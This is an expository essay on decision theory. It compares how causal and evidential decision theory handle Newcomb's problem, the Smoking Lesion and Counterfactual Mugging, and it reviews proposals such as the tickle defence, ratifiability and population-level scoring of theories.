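# The Search for a Decision Theory That One-Boxes, Smokes on the Smoking Lesion and Pays the Counterfactual Mugger

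## What are the three problems, and what do the standard theories say about them?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure of the outcome. The rival theories agree in ordinary cases, such as whether to carry an umbrella or how much insurance to buy. They disagree in a small set of thought experiments where some fact about the world tends to match the agent's choice even though the choice does not cause it.

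In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has already forecast what the agent will do and, based on that forecast, either put a million dollars in a box or left it empty. In the Smoking Lesion, a hidden medical condition both makes people fond of smoking and gives them cancer. In Counterfactual Mugging, a stranger asks the agent for $100 because a coin has landed tails. Had it landed heads, the stranger would have paid $10,000 to anyone who would have handed over the $100 on tails.

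Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) dominate the academic literature. Since the mid-2000s a number of writers, many of them outside university philosophy departments, have looked for one formal procedure that takes only the predictor's box, smokes, and pays the stranger. In their plain forms, CDT and EDT each give exactly one of those three answers. Whether the three answers are right is still disputed, and most specialists in decision theory think it is a mistake to take only the one box.

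### Expected utility, evidence and intervention

Both theories rank acts by expected utility. To find it, the agent lists an act's possible outcomes, assigns each a number for how much she values it (its utility), multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results. A ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads has an expected value of $5. Writers on these problems usually let dollars stand for utility, so that a second million is worth as much as the first. Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that this is only a convenience, since one could change the sums of money to restore the same ratios.

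The dispute is over which probabilities go into the sum. An outcome's probability depends on the act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes CDT as the view that this dependence is causal rather than merely evidential.

A barometer shows the difference between observing something and making it happen. The conditional probability P(storm | needle low) is the probability of a storm given that the needle is low. This is high because falling air pressure causes both. But if somebody pushes the needle down with a finger, the chance of a storm doesn't change. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do operator as a notation for this kind of supposition. P(storm | do(needle low)) is the probability of a storm if someone intervenes to set the needle low.

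Calculating such a probability requires a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe the procedure in *Functional Decision Theory*. One sets the variable to its new value, follows the arrows out of it, and recalculates the probability of everything downstream. Everything else, including the variable's own causes, keeps its old probability. Moving the needle with a finger, for example, cuts its link to the air pressure and does not affect the weather.

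Write V for the value of the outcome and E for expectation. The two theories are then:

- **Evidential decision theory:** choose the act with the highest E(V | act), the expected value conditional on learning that you perform it.
- **Causal decision theory:** choose the act with the highest E(V | do(act)), the expected value when you set the act and hold fixed whatever it does not cause.

In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, Gallow explains that an EDT agent takes whichever act gives her the best news about the world, while a CDT agent takes whichever act does most to improve it. To calculate the difference, Gallow divides the possible states of the world so that the act has no causal influence on which of them obtains. An EDT agent weights each state by its probability given the act, and a CDT agent weights it by its unconditional probability.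 The two theories agree when everything that varies with the act does so because the act causes it, as in an ordinary decision to buy insurance.

An EDT agent cannot evaluate an act she is certain she won't perform, because she would have to condition on something that has probability zero. The figures below assume that she gives each act a nonzero probability.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb and first published by the philosopher Robert Nozick, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or box B alone ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in box B only if it predicted that she would one-box. The contents of the boxes can no longer change.

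| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), the predictor is a being that, as far as you know, has never wrongly predicted one of your choices. Later versions specify the predictor's accuracy, which Yudkowsky and Soares set at 99%.

An EDT agent treats her act as evidence about the forecast. If she takes one box, the probability that box B is full is 0.99, and her expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 once, but give the right figure a few pages later.) If she takes both, the probability that box B is full is 0.01, and her expected winnings are 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box.

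A CDT agent reasons that her choice cannot affect the forecast, so the probability p that box B is full is the same whether she takes one box or two. One-boxing then has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of p, so she takes both boxes. The table shows this without probabilities, since the lower row is better by $1,000 in each column. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing. However, people who reason this way nearly always find box B empty, because the predictor can follow their reasoning too.

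The theories disagree even when the predictor is far from perfect. If the predictor's accuracy is r, then under EDT one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × r and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − r), so one-boxing is better whenever r is above 0.5005. At the 60% accuracy Gallow uses, one-boxing is worth $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000. Neal argues that the example needs no science fiction, because a predictor this accurate could exist with present technology, working from statistical patterns in what people do.

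The predictor's stated accuracy has to hold separately for people who take one box and for people who take two. If 99% of people one-box, a predictor who forecasts one-boxing every time is right 99% of the time overall. But box B is then always full, and an EDT agent who knew this would take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. Neal, who traces the ambiguity to the philosopher Isaac Levi, therefore states the problem so that the predictor is equally accurate for both choices. Several of Neal's other conditions rule out easy ways to avoid the problem. The predictor is part of the physical world and does not see the future directly. The agent has ample time to think again after the money is in place. She plays once, cares only about the money, and knows nothing about herself that should make her think the predictor is more or less reliable for her.

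Nozick tried the problem on friends and students. He reported that almost everyone found the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly on what it was, and each half thought the other was being silly (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*).

Professional philosophers are still divided, with more favouring two boxes than one. PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 survey of philosophers who publish in English, show 39.0% accepting or leaning towards two boxes, 31.2% one box, and 30.8% some other answer. The figures add up to slightly over 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option. They are percentages of 1,071 respondents and exclude another 714 who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

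The split is much more lopsided among specialists. The online commentary *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of the 48 respondents who work on decision theory favour two boxes and 21% favour one. The commentary, written by a committed one-boxer, expresses astonishment at this result. The sample is small, and the figures don't show whether studying decision theory persuades people to two-box or whether two-boxers are more likely to study it. Still, the search for a theory that one-boxes goes against the majority view in the field. The survey had no question on the Smoking Lesion or Counterfactual Mugging.

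### The Smoking Lesion

The philosopher Brian Skyrms published the ancestor of the Smoking Lesion problem in 1980. In the passage that Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* reproduces, Skyrms imagines that a lesion in the artery wall causes hardening of the arteries and also leads people to take in more cholesterol, while cholesterol itself does no harm. Skyrms thought it would be foolish for someone who believed this to turn down Eggs Benedict, because skipping the eggs cannot bring it about that one never had the lesion. His second example came from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who had suggested that smoking and lung cancer go together because a common genetic cause produces both. The evidence went against Fisher, but if he had been right, Skyrms argued, a person who enjoyed smoking would have had no reason to give it up. Later writers merged the two examples into one.

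In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an arterial lesion makes those who have it love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking has no effect on cancer. The agent can't detect the lesion or do anything about it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

A CDT agent smokes. If her probability of having the lesion is q, setting her act to either smoking or abstaining gives her a 0.99 − 0.98q chance of avoiding cancer, and smoking adds $1,000.

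An EDT agent's calculation depends on how strongly her smoking would indicate that she has the lesion. In the extreme case, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. If she smokes, she has the lesion, her chance of survival is 1%, and she expects $10,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. If she abstains, she expects $990,000. These figures match those in Newcomb's problem because an EDT agent does the same calculation in both, with "smoking" in place of "two-boxing" and "cancer" in place of "empty box".

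A much weaker link would be enough to stop her from smoking. Each percentage point by which smoking raises her probability of having the lesion lowers the expected value of smoking by $9,800, so a difference of just over a tenth of a point outweighs the $1,000 of pleasure. She abstains, even though doing so does not make her healthier.

Most people find this a bad answer, and it is the standard objection to EDT. Some of EDT's defenders reply that an agent who already knows how much she wants to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion from the fact that she smokes. This reply is called the tickle defence, and because of it, any claim that EDT forbids smoking needs the qualification "in its plain form".

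### Counterfactual Mugging

Vladimir Nesov posted this problem on the internet forum LessWrong in March 2009, forty years after Newcomb's problem appeared in print. In Nesov (2009), *Counterfactual Mugging*, a predictor called Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You know that Omega is honest and predicts well.

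Nesov rules out several reasons you might have for paying. You will never meet Omega again, so you have no reputation to build, and paying changes nothing else in the world. The coin is deterministic, so you can't argue that a copy of you in another branch of a quantum universe is collecting the $10,000. You also learn of the game only after the coin has landed. Had you known beforehand, you could have made a binding promise to pay, for example by contracting to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if you ever refused Omega's request.

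Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth an average of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, because it brings in $10,000 half the time and costs $100 the other half. Being someone who refuses brings in nothing either way. After the coin has landed tails, paying is worth minus $100 and refusing is worth zero. The act is the same in both calculations, and only the agent's knowledge has changed.

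Omega's infallibility is not doing the work here either. Suppose that its prediction is right with probability p, for payers and refusers alike. A payer then loses $100 on tails and wins $10,000 on heads with probability p, which averages out at 5,000p − 50 dollars. A refuser loses nothing on tails, and on heads wins the $10,000 only if Omega has misjudged her, for an average of 5,000(1 − p). Paying is the better plan when

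5,000p − 50 > 5,000 − 5,000p,

that is, when p is greater than 0.505. With a 99% accurate Omega the two plans are worth $4,900 and $50. The same rule fixes this threshold and the 50.05% of Newcomb's problem: the predictor's accuracy has to exceed one half by half the ratio of the small sum to the large one. In Newcomb's problem the small sum is a thousandth of the large one, and in the mugging it is a hundredth.

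CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay because both theories require the agent to update before she compares her options. Updating means replacing her earlier probabilities with probabilities conditional on what she has observed. Written in full, the quantities that Yudkowsky and Soares give are E(V | observation, act) for EDT and E(V | observation, do(act)) for CDT. When the observation is "tails", every outcome in which the coin came up heads has probability zero, so the $10,000 drops out of the sum. On either theory, paying then has an expected value of minus $100 and refusing has an expected value of zero.

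An EDT agent also refuses to pay, though this is less obvious, because she left $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem just for the good news it gave her. Paying Omega would also be good news of a kind, since it suggests that Omega would have predicted payment and rewarded her on heads. But she knows that the coin did not land heads, and she gives no weight to good news about a situation she knows is not real.

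In Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the agent sees the million in box B. An EDT agent now takes both boxes, because she is certain to get $1,001,000 if she takes both and $1,000,000 if she takes only box B. This shows that her one-boxing in the original problem depended on her not knowing what was in box B.

### The standard verdicts

| Problem | EDT (plain form) | CDT | Answer the search aims at |
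|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| Smoking Lesion | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |
| Counterfactual Mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

The table shows how most writers apply the two theories, but some dispute the top row. Gallow calls the usual reading of Newcomb's problem standard "but by no means universal" and reports two ways of resisting it. José Luis Bermúdez holds that in realistic cases an EDT agent can gather all the readily available evidence about the forecast before she acts. She then learns nothing new from her act, so she takes the sure money, as a CDT agent would. Huw Price and Yang Liu argue instead that the agent should regard her choice as a cause of the earlier forecast, so that a CDT agent takes one box.

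Neal also concludes that CDT recommends one-boxing, but for a different reason and only when the predictor is almost never wrong. Neal argues that such a predictor would have to simulate the agent's thinking in so much detail that the simulation would itself be conscious. An agent deliberating in front of the boxes could not then tell whether she was the original or the simulation, and if she were the simulation, taking one box would cause the predictor to put the million in it. When the predictor is merely good, Neal thinks that CDT requires two-boxing and that CDT is right.

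Under these readings, no theory recommends all three of one-boxing, smoking and paying. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a consistent agent cannot even both one-box and smoke.

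## Can one agent consistently take one box and smoke?

Gibbard and Harper compared Newcomb's problem with a story about King Solomon, not with smoking. Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He knows that kings who lack charisma often send for other men's wives and often lose their thrones to revolts, while charismatic kings rarely do either. Sending for the woman wouldn't cause a revolt, because people rebel against uncharismatic kings for their sneaky and ignoble bearing. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) quotes their remark that Newcomb's problem "has the same structure as the case of Solomon".

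The Smoking Lesion has that structure too. If Solomon should send for the woman because doing so cannot cause him to lose his throne, then the smoker should smoke and the person facing the boxes should take both. If she should instead take only one because of what her choice would indicate, then Solomon and the smoker should abstain. By this argument, an agent who one-boxes and smokes is switching between two theories.

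### One structure under two sets of names

Yudkowsky and Soares give the two problems the same stakes, so one can turn either story into the other by renaming its parts.

| Role in the story | Newcomb's problem | Smoking Lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden condition | Predisposition to take both boxes | Lesion |
| Act the condition makes likely | Taking both boxes | Smoking |
| Sure gain from the act | $1,000 | Pleasure worth $1,000 |
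| Bad result of the condition | Prediction of two-boxing | Cancer |
| What the agent has if she escapes it | $1,000,000 in box B | Survival, worth $1,000,000 |

Let A be 1 if the agent takes both boxes or smokes, and 0 otherwise. Let Y be 1 if the bad result occurs, and 0 otherwise. In both stories her payoff is

1,000 × A + 1,000,000 × (1 − Y),

and the hidden condition influences both A and Y, while A has no influence on Y. CDT therefore picks A = 1 in both, and EDT picks A = 0 in both if the act raises the probability of Y by more than 0.001. Neither calculation has any place for the fact that Y is a forecast in one story and a disease in the other.

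Mixing causal and evidential decision theory doesn't help. Yudkowsky reports that Nozick suggested in 1993 that people weigh causal and evidential expected utility together, which could explain why someone one-boxes when a million dollars is at stake and follows CDT when the evidential stakes are lower. But if Newcomb's problem and the Smoking Lesion have the same stakes and probabilities, the mixture has the same inputs in both and gives the same answer.

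In 1969 Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes, asked one-boxers what difference between the cases justified ignoring dominance in one and following it in the other. He did not think their failure to find one would settle the matter, and wrote that anyone who uses the clear case to decide the unclear one must also explain why only one is clear.

The forum post *Counterfactuals* tries to explain why people answer Newcomb's problem and the Smoking Lesion differently. We can imagine that the lesion's hormones never reach the brain and still recognise the story, because the lesion still causes cancer. It is harder to imagine someone's brain settling on one box while she takes two, unless we add something new, such as a chip that overrides her brain. The post concludes that our judgments depend partly on how tightly the parts of the situation are connected and partly on conventions about what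 counts as the same problem. This might explain why people treat the two problems differently, but it doesn't show that they are right to.

### Dominance and the missing million

The causal theorist's main argument for taking both boxes is dominance. Dominance arguments fail when the act affects which possibility is real. A student can't justify not studying by reasoning that she will be happier for it whether she passes or fails, because studying affects whether she passes. But the contents of box B are already fixed when you choose. Yudkowsky suggests imagining that the box has no back, so a friend behind it can see whether the million is there. Whatever the friend sees, she knows you would leave with more money if you took both boxes.

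A two-boxer can accept that her choice is bad news. In a letter to David Lewis, Stalnaker (1980) says that after taking both boxes it is rational to bet that you won't get the million, though it would have been rational to bet that you would if you had taken only one. He sees no reason to regret the choice, since choosing differently would have changed the fair betting odds but not the facts.

One-boxers reply that they end up with far more money than two-boxers, and that everyone knows this in advance. In the dialogue that opens *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer called Erica asks her two-boxing friend, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", even though she agrees that she would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes.

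In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answers that the million was already out of the two-boxers' reach when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". On this view, comparing the two groups' winnings is unfair because they were offered different amounts. Almost all the one-boxers took $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000, while almost all the two-boxers took $1,000 when the alternative was nothing.

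Lewis did not think this reply should convince a one-boxer. He asked whether a predictor could do the same to EDT by leaving the million only for people he expects to make the choice EDT counts as irrational. If EDT counts one-boxing as irrational, the million goes to one-boxers, which makes one-boxing excellent news, so EDT recommends it after all. The same happens if EDT counts two-boxing as irrational. If EDT is indifferent, nobody gets the million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and EDT is not indifferent. The game is therefore impossible for an agent who knows the rules. Lewis calls the result a standoff, in which one-boxers can consistently treat foreseeable riches as a sign of rationality and two-boxers can consistently deny it.

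His proof assumes that the agent can't see whether box B contains the million. In Drescher's version with transparent boxes, a good predictor foresees that an EDT agent will take both and leaves box B empty. She gets $1,000, while people who would have left the $1,000 behind get the million. Defenders of EDT who criticize two-boxers for ending up poorer face the same objection here.

Yudkowsky and Soares object to a related argument, which they attribute to the philosopher James Joyce. As they summarise it, refraining from smoking is clearly irrational, one-boxing is irrational by analogy, and Newcomb's predictor therefore rewards irrationality. They accept this as a reasonable criticism of someone who one-boxes and refrains, since refraining is independent evidence that she reasons badly. There is no such evidence against someone who one-boxes and smokes, and calling her irrational for one-boxing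 assumes the point in dispute. They add that the predictor responds only to the predicted choice and would reward any reasoning that led to one-boxing. Whether this makes the problem fair is disputed.

*Two-boxing is irrational* argues against the causal theorist's use of "if". An undecided agent thinks it very probable that she will get only $1,000 if she takes both boxes. She therefore has good reason to say "if I were to take both, I would get only $1,000", and none to say that she would get $1,001,000. She also knows that if she takes one box, she will leave behind $1,000 she could have had. Lewis would reply that when she says she would get only $1,000 by taking both, she is reasoning backwards from the act to its causes, which is legitimate in forecasting but not in choosing. The dispute remains unresolved because each side has a reading of "if" that supports its answer.

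The appeal to riches also causes trouble for a one-boxer who wants to smoke, because smokers in the Smoking Lesion do badly. Yudkowsky's version of the problem replaces smoking with chewing gum. In it, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. Yet chewing gum lowers the risk from 99% to 89% for people with a certain gene, and from 11% to 8% for people without it. Chewers die more often because the gene makes people more likely both to chew gum and to get abscesses. Somebody who judged by results alone would wrongly conclude that people should avoid gum. To one-box and still chew gum, an agent needs a reason to count the one-boxers' wealth in favour of one-boxing without counting the abstainers' health in favour of abstaining.

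### What would the agent pay to be bound?

One way to find such a reason is to ask what the agent would do if she could commit in advance. Suppose a CDT agent hears about Newcomb's problem before the predictor has examined her, and someone offers her a contract that will force her to take one box. She should sign, because signing causes the predictor to expect one-boxing. If the predictor is 99% accurate, she expects $990,000 with the contract and $11,000 without it, so she would pay up to $979,000 for it.

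Now suppose someone offers her a contract that will stop her from smoking. Signing wouldn't remove the lesion or lower her risk of cancer, and she would lose pleasure worth $1,000 to her. So she would refuse to sign for less than $1,000.

Yudkowsky uses this contrast to argue that the problems differ in structure even by a CDT agent's own standards. The table of renamed parts hides the difference because it covers only what happens after the hidden condition is in place. Before then, the agent can change the predisposition that the predictor will detect, but no promise or contract changes whether she has the lesion.

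EDT fails a similar test in a problem Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. A clinical trial randomly gives each participant one of two sodas. The first creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and comes with a $1,000,000 prize. The second creates an unconscious desire for vanilla and comes with no prize. Participants then choose an ice cream, and anyone who eats vanilla gets $1,000. In the past, 90% of those who chose chocolate had drunk the first soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the second.

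An EDT agent expects $900,000 from chocolate and $101,000 from vanilla when she chooses her ice cream, so she eats chocolate. Before the trial, however, committing to a flavour would give her no evidence about which soda she will get. She then expects $500,000 from committing to chocolate and $501,000 from committing to vanilla, so she would commit to vanilla.

Each theory therefore has a problem in which its followers would pay to prevent themselves from following it later. Someone who takes one box and eats vanilla makes the same choice whether they decide in advance or at the time. Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. Three one-boxed, and all four chose vanilla, though one first said chocolate. The sample is too small to show how common the combination is, but it shows that some people who one-box are not following EDT.

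Yudkowsky also argues that a CDT agent is inconsistent over time. The predictor forecasts people who committed early and people who decide on the spot equally well, so a one-boxer receives the same amount either way. Yet the CDT agent wants to one-box at the earlier time and two-box at the later one. A causal theorist can answer that the earlier decision causes the million to be in the box and the later one doesn't, which is a good reason to decide differently. Yudkowsky replies that an EDT agent could make a parallel excuse in Newcomb's Soda, since choosing vanilla has a different news value before the soda than after it. He thinks we should accept both excuses or neither, though he admits that he has not yet justified judging consistency by outcomes alone.

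Others who accept the contrast between the contracts reject this conclusion. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor gathers his information. Burgess says you should commit yourself to one-boxing in the first stage, but that in the second the evidence unequivocally supports taking both boxes. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares this with the toxin puzzle, in which someone offers you a fortune if tonight you intend to drink a mildly unpleasant toxin tomorrow. You have a reason to form the intention, but by tomorrow the money will already be yours or not, so you will have no reason to drink.

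In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz agrees that anyone able to bind herself before the prediction should do so. But Schwarz describes the bound agent as an automaton who later carries out a plan without making a decision, so her taking one box doesn't show what an unbound agent should decide. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* uses a more extreme case to separate the value of a disposition from the rationality of the acts it produces. If a demon were going to torture everyone whose rational capacities exceeded some minimum, you would have good reason to make yourself less rational, but your later mistakes would still be irrational.

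A disposition to one-box is also not obviously worth having in general. Schwarz imagines a demon who puts $1,000,000 in a box only for people she believes would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the demon's own game, but people who would one-box in Newcomb's problem leave with $1,000, while two-boxers leave with $1,001,000. Whether it pays to become a one-boxer before you know which problem you will face therefore depends on which predictors you are likely to meet.

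### Imposing a theory on a whole population

Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (June 2026) proposes a way to score theories that extends this idea of settling the matter in advance. Sjölander complains that writers on these problems often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He defines it from the standpoint of a policy-maker who can decide, perhaps through education, which theory everyone will follow.

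The framework uses structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and a random term that stands for everything else that affects it. An agent is one setting of all the random terms, and the population is the probability distribution over these settings. Sjölander adds two variables to the usual diagram, the decision theory an agent follows (D) and her subjective model of the world (M). Together they determine what a CDT or EDT agent does.

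One scores a theory d by setting D to d for everybody, working out what each agent would then do and receive, and averaging the resulting utilities. Sjölander writes this average as E(U(d)), where U(d) is the utility an agent would have if an intervention gave her theory d. It can differ from the average utility of people who already follow d, because those people may share other traits that affect their utility.

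On the Smoking Lesion, CDT scores at least as well as EDT, assuming that each agent's model is correct about the quantities her theory uses and that a theory affects utility only through the act it recommends. Because each theory uses only population averages, agents with correct models who follow the same theory all choose the same act. CDT picks the act that would have the best average result if everyone performed it, so no theory that gives everyone the same act can do better. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, CDT has everyone smoke and EDT has everyone abstain. Cancer is equally common either way, and the CDT population is better off by $1,000 per person.

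EDT agents abstain here only if their models match the population as it was *before* the intervention. Sjölander notes that the lesion can influence smoking only if some agents follow neither theory, because the choices of CDT and EDT agents depend only on their theory and their model. In his main diagram, the lesion affects neither. So once everyone follows EDT, smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion, and an EDT agent who knew this would have no reason to abstain.

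Sjölander also introduces a third theory, personal decision theory (PDT), under which each agent should maximise her own utility rather than the population average. If 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off abstaining, and the better result scores 1 and the worse 0, then everyone smokes under CDT and the average score is 0.6. Under PDT, each person does what is better for her, so the average is 1. Under the same two assumptions, PDT scores at least as well as every other theory. But much of PDT's advantage comes from better information, because an agent with a "correct model" under PDT knows exactly what each act would bring her personally, while CDT agents know only the averages.

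### The arrow from theory to prediction

In Newcomb's problem, let x be the small sum and z the large one. Y is now the forecast, with Y = 1 if the predictor expects two-boxing. Sjölander draws no arrow from the act to the forecast, since the forecast comes first. But he does draw one from D to Y, because a predictor who can observe things like eye movements or neural activity may pick up effects of the theory an agent follows. The average payoff under theory d is then

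E(U(d)) = x × P(two-boxing under d) + z × (1 − P(forecast of two-boxing under d)).

CDT and PDT agents take both boxes, and EDT agents take one if the predictor is accurate enough. Sjölander assumes that theories recommending the same act to everyone lead to the same probability of a two-box forecast. Let Δ be the amount by which that probability rises when the population follows CDT instead of EDT. CDT gains x from the second box and loses zΔ through the forecast, so it comes out ahead only if

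Δ < x/z.

At the usual stakes, x/z is 0.001. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, and changing people's theory changes none of these, then Δ is zero and CDT is ahead by $1,000. If the predictor is 99% accurate whichever theory people follow, Δ is 0.98 and EDT is ahead by $979,000. A CDT agent would also pay up to that amount for the one-boxing contract, because imposing EDT before the forecast has the same effect as binding everyone to one box.

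A theory that randomises can sometimes do better than either. Sjölander shows that the best probability of two-boxing can lie between 0 and 1, at the point where the probability of a two-box forecast rises x/z times as fast as the probability of two-boxing. For instance, if the predictor forecast whichever act was more likely, agents could average nearly $1,000,500 by two-boxing slightly less than half the time.

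So the ranking of CDT and EDT depends on the arrow from D to Y. Sjölander thinks the standard wording of Newcomb's problem supports including it, but that wording requires only that the predictor be accurate. A predictor could achieve an excellent record by using background facts that influence which theory people adopt, and would start making mistakes if someone changed those people's theories. Without the arrow, Newcomb's problem has the structure of the Smoking Lesion, and two-boxing scores better.

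Even with the arrow, a causal theorist has no reason to accept that the score shows which choice between the boxes is correct. The policy-maker acts before the forecast, and Burgess and Schwarz also recommend arranging to one-box at that stage. A policy-maker who followed CDT would impose EDT because of its effect on the predictor, but could still think that each person in front of the boxes ought to take both. Assuming that the best theory to impose is also the correct theory of choice would beg the question against two-boxers.

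The measure isn't neutral towards evidentialists either, since it ranks theories by the causal effects of adopting them. Suppose the predictor relies entirely on education, which also strongly influences whether people follow EDT. Changing someone's theory then has no effect on the forecast, and Sjölander's measure favours CDT. But the people who already follow EDT are still the ones who mostly find the million. An evidentialist could insist on comparing the averages of existing followers, and the two sides would then be disagreeing about how to score theories instead of which act is best.

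The measure does answer the charge of inconsistency, though. With the arrow in place, a single standard favours both one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the Smoking Lesion, although none of CDT, EDT and PDT recommends both. An agent could one-box and smoke without contradiction if her theory took into account whether the forecast or the disease depends on how she decides. Functional decision theory is an attempt at such a theory.

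## Is the Smoking Lesion a fair test of evidential decision theory?

Many of EDT's defenders say that it already allows the agent to smoke. If they are right, a one-boxer can smoke without any new theory. They argue that the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, so someone who knows what she wants learns nothing more about the lesion from the fact that she smokes.

### The tickle defence

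The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this reply in the early 1980s. The "tickle" is the urge to smoke, which the agent can feel before she decides whether to smoke.

Suppose 500 people in a population of 1,000 have the lesion. Of those 500, 90% crave cigarettes, compared with 10% of everyone else. Whether or not they have the lesion, 80% of people with the craving smoke, and so do 20% of people without it.

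| | Smokes | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Craving, lesion | 360 | 90 |
| Craving, no lesion | 40 | 10 |
| No craving, lesion | 10 | 40 |
| No craving, no lesion | 90 | 360 |

Altogether, 370 of the 500 smokers have the lesion (74%), compared with 130 of the 500 abstainers (26%). At the stakes used earlier, an EDT agent who knew only these totals would expect $265,800 from smoking and $735,200 from abstaining, so she would abstain.

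But suppose she notices that she craves a cigarette. Only the first two rows now describe people like her. In those rows, 90% of smokers (360 of 400) and 90% of abstainers (90 of 100) have the lesion. Her craving is evidence that she has the lesion, but smoking would be no further evidence of it. She now expects $109,000 from smoking and $108,000 from abstaining, so she smokes.

This only works if she knows about her craving and the lesion affects smoking solely through that craving. If the lesion also made people worse at resisting cravings, smoking would still be evidence of the lesion among people with cravings. More generally, Neal says EDT gives the intuitive answer when the hidden cause influences the choice through beliefs or preferences that the agent is sufficiently aware of.

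Neal still finds the defence "perhaps too clever". He suspects that people approve of smoking here because it doesn't cause the cancer, and that EDT's defenders came up with the tickle afterwards. He may be right about how people reach their verdict, but EDT only has to give the same verdict.

### Ratifiability and its price

Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* presents an evidential theory, found another way for an EDT agent to smoke. He proposed that she choose only ratifiable acts, meaning acts that still look best once she is sure she will choose them. The proposal relies on a difference between deciding to do something and doing it. Someone who has decided to abstain might still light a cigarette, so she can ask which act would be better given that decision.

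Suppose that an agent in the same population can't feel her craving and that her decision gives her evidence about the lesion. If she decides to abstain, her probability of having the lesion is 26%. Switching to smoking wouldn't change that probability, and she would expect $736,200 from smoking instead of $735,200 from abstaining. Abstaining is therefore not ratifiable. If she decides to smoke, the probability is 74%, but smoking is still better by $1,000, so it is ratifiable.

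The same reasoning leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. An agent who has decided to take one box is 99% sure that box B is full, so she expects $991,000 from taking both and $990,000 from taking one. An agent who has decided to take both expects $11,000 from both and $10,000 from one. Only two-boxing is therefore ratifiable. The researcher Abram Demski recalls, in the discussion under his post *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, that one-boxing troubled Jeffrey as much as it did other decision theorists, so Jeffrey wouldn't have minded this result. But it makes ratifiability unsuitable for anyone who wants to one-box and smoke.

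Yudkowsky and Soares say that the tickle defence has the same drawback, referring to Eells's stronger version of it. They interpret this version, like ratification, as a way of making the agent certain that she will two-box. Once she is certain, she can't condition on taking one box.

The simple version doesn't have to lead there. If the predictor relies on a feeling the agent can notice, such as a pang of greed at the sight of the $1,000, she can check for it herself and take both boxes. If the predictor relies on something she can't detect, her choice is still evidence about box B. Neal's conditions for Newcomb's problem, described earlier, rule out the first kind of predictor. An EDT agent could then smoke because she can feel her craving, and one-box because she has no such clue about the prediction.

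### Ahmed's defence

The philosopher Arif Ahmed defends roughly this combination. He regards EDT as the simpler theory, because it doesn't require the agent to know what causes what, and thinks we should keep it unless someone shows that CDT gives better advice. CDT also has an awkward consequence that favours starting with EDT. As Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, CDT implies that rational agents will sometimes choose an undesirable act when a more desirable one is available.

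Causal theorists think medical cases show that CDT gives better advice. *Egan and Agents* says that people can judge these cases more confidently than Newcomb's problem, and takes an example from Huw Price in which Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Eating chocolate doesn't cause migraines, but the bodily state that precedes a migraine makes people eat chocolate. Coco obviously shouldn't give up chocolate, yet plain EDT seems to imply that he should. Lewis called this "the ostrich's useless policy of managing the news".

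Ahmed agrees that the smoker should smoke, but denies that this counts against EDT. As Neal reports his argument, a realistic lesion would make people smoke more whether or not they knew of its link with cancer. CDT and EDT give the same recommendation to people who don't know of the link, so the lesion couldn't make them smoke by changing which theory they follow, and must work through their desires and beliefs. An agent who can sense her desire to smoke then has the tickle, and EDT lets her smoke. Ahmed adds that she isn't in a real Smoking Lesion problem, because both theories give her the same recommendation.

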